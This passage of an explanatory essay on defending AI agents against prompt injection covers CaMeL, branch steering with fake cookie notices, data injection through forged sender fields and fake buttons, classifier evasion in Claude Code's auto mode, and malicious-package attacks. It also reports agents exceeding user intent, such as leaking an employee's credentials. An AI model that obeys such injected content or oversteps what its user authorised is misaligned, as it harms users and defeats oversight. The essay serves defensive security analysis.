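**AG** means "at every point in every possible run", and a tainted value is one from an untrusted source. The agent may therefore pay only when neither the recipient nor the amount came from outside text, but an invoice normally supplies both.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own extension of it, without attacks, on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking jobs. Both systems blocked 17 of these harmless tasks, including 6 of the 16 in banking. Another 22 failed under both because the plan did not do what the user wanted. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the plans, so a stronger one would probably fix some of these failures. It would help less with the blocked tasks, because the policy caused those.

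Debenedetti and colleagues concede that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that people who receive too many approval requests start agreeing to everything. Willison calls CaMeL the first defence he has seen whose designers claim strong guarantees, but he is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies. He writes that he has trouble thinking them through himself, even after two decades in the field.

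A CaMeL policy also covers only one tool call at a time, so it cannot naturally express a rule such as "confirm the payee before paying". Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. In a simulated security office, this check caught all seven plans they had made deliberately unsafe, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They had designed the plans to fall outside what CaMeL can check, so the result illustrates a kind of rule but is little evidence of how often real plans break it.

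Good policies still leave some gaps. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, and attackers may still combine flows of data that are each permitted. The uploads from Claude Cowork worked this way. A plan can also fail to run. *SPA* (2026) discusses designs that hide even the names of the installed tools from the planner. In these designs, the agent stops if no installed tool matches what the plan calls for.

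### Planning for a screen nobody has read

AgentDojo's tools suit CaMeL because they have names and clearly defined inputs. A call to send an email has a field for the recipient, so a policy can check the address. An agent that works through the screen clicks at a pair of coordinates instead, and the same click may log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is there. The agent also normally looks at the screen after every step to decide on the next one, and CaMeL's design does not allow its planner to do this.

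Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) get around this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. The starting point may be unknown, but it is usually predictable. If the user wants a weather forecast, the browser is either open or closed, and a cookie notice either covers the page or doesn't. The planner writes a branch for each case before it has any information about the screen.

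Each part of the plan has three stages, which the researchers call observe, verify and act. The program first has a quarantined vision model describe the screen. Another quarantined model then checks whether the description matches an expected state, such as "a cookie notice is visible". The interpreter follows the branch for that result, in which the vision model finds the coordinates of a button and the software clicks it. The vision model can influence which branch runs, but it cannot add a new one.

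Plans for computer use averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches in 213 lines of code, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

The method does not work for tasks whose steps are in the untrusted text, because the planner would have to read that text to plan them. Suppose an agent has a standing instruction to update the slides when feedback arrives. It could plan in advance to replace one figure with another, because only the slide number and the figure are unknown, but it could not plan for a colleague's request for a new chart and a different slide order.

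### How much usefulness remained

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. They report that it retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already solved without protection. The protected version solved 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first.

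The paper's other headline figure, an improvement of up to 19% for a small open model called UI-TARS, comes from comparing three attempts with protection to one attempt without. On the first attempt, the protected agent solved 51 of the 339 tasks that software can score and the unprotected one solved 60, so the protection made the small model somewhat worse.

Scoring a task by the best of several attempts assumes that someone can tell which one succeeded. The researchers describe this score as an upper bound, and they hope to build software that picks the right plan. Repeated attempts can also cause harm, since a second attempt at a payment may pay the bill twice.

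The choice of planner mattered most. On a subset of 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 within five attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 5. All of these models date from 2025, and Foerster and colleagues expect better planners to close more of the gap. Their method used only 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Fides, a Microsoft design that plans one step at a time without seeing the data, did about as well on 60 tasks but used 29.6 times as many.

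### Steering the agent between branches

An attacker who cannot add a step can still try to choose among the steps already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Nearly every plan for a website begins by looking for a cookie notice and closing it, so they put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The vision model returned the fake notice's coordinates, the agent clicked, and the browser opened the attacker's page. The rest of the plan would then run on that page, where the agent could type text intended for the real one.

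They tried two kinds of checker against the attack. One compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure, and the other had additional models review the screenshot. The checkers caught five or six out of ten fake notices, depending on the type of advertisement, but also stopped three or four of 17 harmless tasks. In a separate attack, the researchers altered the pixels of an advertising banner on a screenshot of a medicines website. UI-TARS then clicked on a particular drug instead of the link the user wanted and gave a plausible reason, which got past both checkers. That attack relied on access to the open model's inner workings.

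The researchers assume an attacker who knows the task and can roughly predict the plan, which is a demanding assumption. They also rank what such an attacker could achieve. The attacker cannot make the agent take an action that is missing from the plan. Sending the agent to another site takes a single deception. Diverting a transfer requires a plan that already includes one, a logged-in account and at least two consistent deceptions, such as a false recipient field and a false confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something out.

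CaMeL's label policies would be the natural defence against a false recipient, but Foerster and colleagues left them out. A payment policy only works if the system can tell that an action is a payment, and a click does not carry that information. The computer-use version therefore keeps the fixed plan but drops the labels, including the reader labels that addressed the trifecta.

### Allowing a tool and allowing a call

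Even where an agent has proper tools, most software for building agents checks less than CaMeL does. Mellafe Zuvic, whose ScopeGate program refuses payments to unlisted accounts, distinguishes between giving an agent a tool and authorising a particular call. For example, an agent that has a tool for issuing refunds may still need authorisation to send a particular amount to a particular account for a particular user.

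His audit shows how agent software omits the second decision. LangChain takes the tool's name from the model's output, looks it up in a list and runs it with the values the model supplied. It may check the format of those values, so it would reject a payment without an account number, but it would accept the attacker's account number in place of the merchant's. LlamaIndex works in much the same way, and if the model names a tool that doesn't exist, it returns an error to the model instead of raising a security alert. Stripe's toolkit lets the operator restrict the types of action and the rights of the access key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model chose. Mellafe Zuvic read only public code, so Stripe's own servers may make further checks.

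ScopeGate's rules must come from somewhere the model cannot write to. If a model drew up the list of approved payees, the text that corrupted the payment could corrupt the list too. The checking code can also be faulty. An early version of ScopeGate let through an amount of "not a number", a special value for which the test "is this above the ceiling?" is always false. Its developer fixed the fault after his own tests exposed it. In the 40 rounds against an adaptive attacker, only 29 attempts were well-formed unauthorised calls, so the perfect score is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds.

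### Who must take part in an action

A check on one tool achieves little if the agent can get the same result another way. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures this by listing outcomes instead of tools. For each outcome, it looks for the smallest groups of participants (the user, the agent or a reviewer) that can bring it about.

The paper illustrates the method with a bank. If the employee who handles complaints cannot make payments, no group can compensate a customer. If she has direct access to the payment system, she can do it alone. If a payment reviewer must approve her request, the smallest group that can do it is the two of them.

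Chen and colleagues applied this to three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, in 13 settings. They considered 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of credentials or deleting a file outside the project. Codex could bring about 597 of them in its cautious mode and all 599 in its "Full Access" mode, but the cautious mode required the user's approval for 279 and Full Access required it for none. OpenCode's planning mode stops the main agent from editing files with the editing tool, yet it allowed the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary mode, all without the user's approval, because the agent could still edit files through the command shell. Gemini's planning mode removes the shell and allowed only 76.

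For the deputy explanation, the most useful number is how many outcomes the agent can achieve alone, since a stranger who misleads the agent gains at least those. In Codex that number is 318 in the cautious mode and 599 with Full Access. Requiring a larger group to agree offers less reassurance than the count suggests. Codex scores the same whether the user approves requests herself or a second model approves them in her place. The method identifies who must agree, but not whether the reviewer would notice anything wrong, and a model that reads the same planted text may be fooled along with the agent.

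### False data without an instruction

CaMeL's fixed plan stops planted text from acting as a command. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, show how an attack can work without commands. Much of what an agent reads combines trusted facts from a service, such as an email's sender, with text that anyone can write, such as the email's body, and uses punctuation to separate them. An attacker can write an email whose body imitates the end of one message and the start of another with a false sender. The mail program treats all of it as body text, but a language model may take it for a second, genuine email from that sender.

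The imitation doesn't have to be exact. Programs usually escape quotation marks in the body so that other programs won't confuse them with real separators, but models often misread them as separators anyway. The attack still worked against GPT-5.2 in about 39% of trials when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks.

Choi and colleagues used this against commercial agents. In a web shop, they posted a review containing a fake "Read More" button with the same ID number as the real "Buy Now" button. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser could all be led to click it while summarising reviews, and the click bought the product. Claude in Chrome asked for the user's confirmation first, but the message did not identify the button. ChatGPT Atlas resisted because it gave each button a random identifier that the attacker could not predict. In other tests, three coding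 agents ran the attacker's commands after reading GitHub comments that appeared to come from a project's maintainer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the reports.

They then measured the attack on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2, using 108 data injections and 96 ordinary tasks.

| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
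| Progent, a system of rules for tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Only 0.2% of the benchmark's older attacks, which rely on planted instructions, succeeded against the same undefended agent. With its label policies switched off, CaMeL still let through 25.0% of the data injections, because the quarantined model extracted the wrong values and the fixed plan used them. In its normal mode, CaMeL let through 23.1%, which Choi and colleagues trace to a programming error. Values lost their untrusted label when the quarantined model extracted them, so the policies had no label to check.

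Strict mode also marks whatever happens inside a branch as untrusted if untrusted data selected that branch, much as the provenance tracking of Rajani and colleagues does. This would work poorly for a computer-use agent. In the plans that Foerster and colleagues studied, about 60% of branches depended on a model's reading of the screen or page, so strict mode would mark a large share of the agent's actions as untrusted.

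Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, rate CaMeL as fully protecting both the user's instructions and the flow of data. That rating applies to the design, and the error Choi and colleagues found shows how far an implementation can fall short of it. Qu and colleagues also identify two gaps in the design. It trusts the tools, so it would not detect a malicious skill like those that spread through ClawHub. It also does not protect the agent's judgement. For example, if a research paper claims that leading experts consider it the best in its field, a reviewing agent may score it higher, although the text gives no order and breaks no rule.

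### One invoice through every check

Suppose a user tells her agent, "Pay today's invoice from the plumber." The invoice is for £180, and the agent has a mail tool and a payment tool. CaMeL's planner writes three steps: find today's email from the plumber, have the quarantined model extract the account number and amount, and pay the invoice.

If the invoice contains hidden text asking for her bank statements, the statements are not sent. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can return only an account number and an amount, and the plan has no step that sends statements.

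If an impostor has changed the account number, the plan would still run as written and pay him, but the labels stop the payment because the number came from an email. They stop genuine bills for the same reason. The software then shows her the account and the amount, which protects her only if she compares them with something other than the invoice.

The impostor might instead write from his own address and make part of his email look like a separate message from the plumber. If ordinary code searches the mailbox by sender, it will not match his email. If the quarantined model has to pick the right invoice out of the whole inbox, it may choose the fake. The labels still mark the result as untrusted if the software carries them along correctly.

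ScopeGate checks the payment itself, whatever the labels contain. The last column of the table uses the earlier example's £200 ceiling and its payee list, which includes the plumber.

| What arrives | Fixed plan only | Plan and source labels | Payee list and £200 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bill for £180 | Paid | Held for approval | Paid |
| Hidden request for bank statements | No effect | No effect | Depends on the limits on the mail tool |
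| Impostor's account number | Paid to impostor | Held for approval | Refused |
| Genuine account, bill inflated to £195 | Paid | Held for approval | Paid |

With a fixed plan, the planner can take the account number from the user's saved payees and only the amount from the invoice, so an impostor's account number never enters the payment. A policy that accepts amounts from emails up to the £200 ceiling would then let genuine bills through. An inflated bill could still get through, but the user would lose at most the difference between the true price and £200.

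AuthorityLens also raises the question of whether the payment tool is the only way to move the money. If the agent can open the bank's website in a browser where the user is signed in, it can pay by clicking, which bypasses ScopeGate. Requiring the user to confirm each transfer in the bank's own app prevents the agent from doing this alone, because the smallest group that can move money then includes her.

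An agent that can pay only by clicking has the weakest protection. Following its plan, it opens the bank's page, types the account number and amount into separate boxes, and clicks a button. The software cannot distinguish the box that determines who gets the money from any other, so it has no payment policy to apply. An attacker needs the two coordinated deceptions that Foerster and colleagues describe only when parts of the bank's page have to be faked. With a forged invoice, one false account number is enough, because the agent's plan already has it type that number into the right box. Limits that the user sets at the bank would still apply, because the bank enforces them however the payment is made.

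### The four questions

The deputy explanation predicts the attacks that still work when the plan is fixed. The fake cookie notice and the fake "Read More" button both let a stranger control how the agent uses the user's rights, and neither has to take any data. The trifecta does not predict an unwanted purchase, but it does predict the flaw that DeepMind's researchers found, because a system that reads meeting notes and sends private documents has all three parts, even if several models share the work.

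For the same reason, the trifecta doesn't distinguish an agent with CaMeL from one without it. Both have private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel, so someone who only counted these parts would rate them equally dangerous. The deputy explanation distinguishes them by tracing which untrusted text can influence the use of which of the user's permissions. AuthorityLens measures part of this, but its 599 outcomes concern coding agents, and it counts reading a credentials file the same as changing a minor setting.

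CaMeL's reader labels address the lethal trifecta by narrowing the outbound channel, though they don't close it. Its fixed plan, source labels and checks on individual calls address the confused deputy problem. The source labels fully stopped data injection only in strict mode, in which the agent finished fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as it did unprotected. A payee list interferes much less with ordinary tasks, but it covers only payments, and someone has to keep it up to date.

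The fixed plan is the only part of the design that has been tested on the screen, and it solved 28% of Claude's tasks on the first attempt. A user who also wants the labels needs an agent that connects directly to the mail service and the bank. Claude already tries a direct connection before using the screen, but many of the older programs that people want a desktop agent for don't have one.

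## Claude Code's automatic approvals: can the model resist injection?

Both explanations assume that planted text can fool the model, and CaMeL gives up much of the agent's usefulness on the same assumption. If models stopped obeying such text, an agent could read anything and act across every app with far less risk. Anthropic's tests of Claude Code are the strongest evidence so far that models are getting close to this.

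Claude Code is a coding agent that works in the user's terminal, so it can change her files and run commands with her permissions. It used to ask her before most of these actions. In auto mode, a second model decides whether to approve them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in this mode since 14 August. In October, the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

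### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of defense. A probe scans the files, web pages and command output that the agent reads, and adds a warning when something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A classifier then judges shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project before they run. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without this check.

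The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, where hostile text would arrive. If a planted file gets the agent to post the user's passwords to a website, the classifier can still recognise, without receiving the file, that the user did not ask for this. CaMeL's planner also works without the hostile text, but auto mode has no fixed plan and relies on a model to judge each step.

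After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic has also added a check on whether code is being uploaded to a public or private repository. Microsoft's labels make a similar distinction, but with fixed rules.

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" does not authorise the agent to overwrite a project's history. Applying the deputy explanation involves the same difficulty of deciding what a user has endorsed.

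### How often people refuse a dangerous command

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

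Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since about five out of six approved the command even when they were fresh.

Anthropic paid for this study, which favours a product Anthropic sells. The testers were not protecting their own files, which may have made them careless. Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, but most of those prompts are harmless, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous ones they would catch. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The result for the human testers is probably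 right in direction, but its size is less certain.

Adding a person to auto mode would have helped very little. Auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for auto mode alone.

This weakens every rule that falls back on human approval. Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent all three risky properties if a person supervises it, Google asks Gemini's users to confirm sensitive actions, and CaMeL sends blocked payments to the user for approval. The dangerous commands in the study were recognisable, but an impostor's account number looks like any other, so people would probably do worse with the plumber's invoice.

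Asking users to make fewer, larger decisions may work better. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this does not show that they spot danger in plans. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action closely, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to working systems.

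### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned the second evaluation, on prompt injection, from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm wrote 72 scenarios and did not share them with Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. The firm ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting.

| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
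|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The second row suggests that the models' own resistance stopped most of the attacks. If the average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to catch. Protective software made more difference in another test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports from Anthropic's documentation that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.7% of cases without the software and in none of 129 browser scenarios with it.

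A score of zero doesn't rule out a small failure rate. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%, using a 95% upper bound. But ten runs of the same scenario are unlikely to be independent. Counting each of the 72 scenarios as a single trial raises the bound to about 4%.

The test also did not cover the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, because Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser tools. The attackers had refined their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer models or to auto mode.

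In a two-week exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment. The classifier's miss rate across Apollo's shared and withheld attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so ordinary use should produce fewer misses.

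### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines the difference between a fixed test and a persistent attacker. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaking and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers revised their attacks on each defence according to what had worked, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

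The defences included special instructions, extra training, and detectors that screen text for attacks. One defence ran the agent twice and compared its actions, much like the double simulation that Nassi and colleagues proposed for Gemini. It failed 95% of the time against an attacker who knew how it worked. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the participants collectively succeeded in all.

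Nasr and colleagues conclude that a low attack success rate on a small, fixed set of attacks gives a false sense of security, though they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Trajectory Labs used scenarios that were new to the models, which is better than reusing a public list, but its results do not show what would happen if attackers could keep revising the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues' 2025 study does not show that auto mode would fail, because it tested older models and none of its 12 defences combined a resistant model with a classifier that never receives the hostile text. Nicholas Carlini contributed to both that study and Anthropic's article.

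Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which The Decoder also reports, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

### Malicious packages

An Anthropic employee joked that the August article should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied the day after the article appeared. He accepted that auto mode is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude Code's users, but wanted more independent confirmation.

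Willison worried most about malicious software packages. Programmers routinely download packages, which are code written by other people. Suppose a project's instructions say to fetch a helper program before running the tests, and that program steals the user's data. The user asked the agent to run the tests, and fetching a helper is a normal step. Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would prevent this. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

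The worry is reasonable given the classifier's design. The classifier can evaluate code the agent wrote, because that code is among the actions it receives, but it does not receive the contents of a program the agent downloads and runs.

### Independent tests

In July, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* described a similar attack by other researchers, in which Claude Code or Codex ran malicious code while reviewing someone else's software. The attack worked with Sonnet 5, one of the three models that later scored zero in Trajectory Labs' results.

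In late August, Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that asking Claude Code to summarise a website could lead it to run an attacker's code. With Opus 5 and auto mode on, the attack succeeded in 60–80% of a small number of runs. In a few runs, Claude tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the command.

Willison (2026) first described the attack as prompt injection. After a reader objected, he agreed that the model had not followed malicious instructions from the website and relabeled it a "confused environment" attack. A model could therefore pass every test of whether it resists planted instructions and still run a stranger's code.

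In October, Wu's group at Singapore Management University measured how often auto mode misses harm of this kind. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other approval systems on two sets of tasks. One has 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm, such as a leaked password. The other has 102 in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file.

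With auto mode on, 14.8% of the first set and 62.7% of the second ended in harm. Without any approval system, the figures were 19.7% and 71.6%, but these runs used different agent software, so the gap is only a rough measure of auto mode's effect. To explain the failures, the researchers give the example of the command "make clean", which may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show.

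The researchers then replaced Claude Code's classifier with their own system, Caper. It runs each command in a disposable environment without network access, shows the resulting changes to a model, and undoes them if the model doesn't approve. The harm rate fell to 10.0% on the first set and 6.9% on the second. Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the disposable environment, and an attacker could write code that appears harmless during the trial run.

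These tests did not use Claude as the agent or Anthropic's model as the classifier, so they are better evidence about auto mode's design than about its performance in normal use. The researchers also built the second set of tasks themselves, and neither set includes an attacker who adapts.

*Ajar* (2026), a paper on how much privilege agent defences leave open, reports a different limitation. Auto mode allowed every action tested when the instruction for it was in the user's own message. That is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but in Anthropic's February exercise, Claude sent out the credentials of an employee who had entered a prompt written by someone else. Anthropic has since put data theft in a category that the classifier is meant never to approve, even if the user asks, so this limitation may matter more for other kinds of harm.

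### If injection becomes rare

The NCSC's view that prompt injection may never be fully fixed is compatible with a success rate close to zero. If a stranger emailed the same planted text to 10,000 people whose agents obey it 0.1% of the time, about ten agents would follow it. The harm to those ten people would depend on what their agents can reach and do, which both explanations address.

The same average rate can also describe different situations. A rate of 0.1% may mean that every attack works once in a thousand tries, or that one attack in a thousand works every time. The second is worse, because whoever finds that attack can reuse it on everyone with the same agent. Rehberger's result resembles the second case, since his attack worked in most of his runs against an agent that had shown a zero attack success rate in other tests.

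Better models therefore make it reasonable to allow an agent more than before, especially where a mistake does little harm and can be undone. They are a weaker reason to connect it to a bank account. A user can set a £200 payment limit and know it will still hold tomorrow, but a model's measured success rate at resisting injection may change when an attacker finds a new method.

In the trifecta explanation, a model that resists injection makes data theft less likely but doesn't remove any of the three parts. Willison's objection to filters that catch only most attacks therefore still applies. The objection is most convincing for a company or journalist that attackers target specifically. Ordinary users who mostly meet mass-produced attacks gain more from a resistant model.

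The confused deputy explanation depends less on whether the agent obeys planted text. An agent that never obeyed it could still run a malicious package with the user's rights, as in Hardy's Trojan horse. It could also take "clean up the PR" as permission for something the user did not want. In either case, the user's rights would determine how much harm followed.

### The four questions

Claude Code can read private files, take in outside text and run commands that reach the internet. Both explanations predicted what an attacker could gain from these abilities, but they could not predict how often an attack would succeed. Neither fully covers Rehberger's attack, because the model did not obey planted instructions, although the code still ran with the user's permissions.

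Neither explanation distinguishes Claude without permission checks from GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Both agents had all three parts of the trifecta and similar authority, yet attacks succeeded roughly 200 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol in Trajectory Labs' test. Someone choosing between two agents should therefore look at measured resistance to injection as well as design.

Under the trifecta explanation, the fix is to restrict the outbound channel. Rehberger recommends this, and also running unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, keeping credentials out of their reach and monitoring them. These measures would have limited the damage from his attack but not stopped the code from running. According to Anthropic, isolating agents this way is safe but takes work to maintain, because the user must configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest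 of the computer breaks the isolation.

The deputy explanation suggests comparing each action with what the user authorised, which is roughly what auto mode does. This check rarely interrupts harmless work and would stop many careless or openly malicious commands, but the results of Wu and colleagues suggest it would miss most of the harm hidden inside a tool. Keeping bank passwords and cloud credentials off the agent's machine would protect them even when the check misses an attack, but the agent could no longer do any job that needs them.
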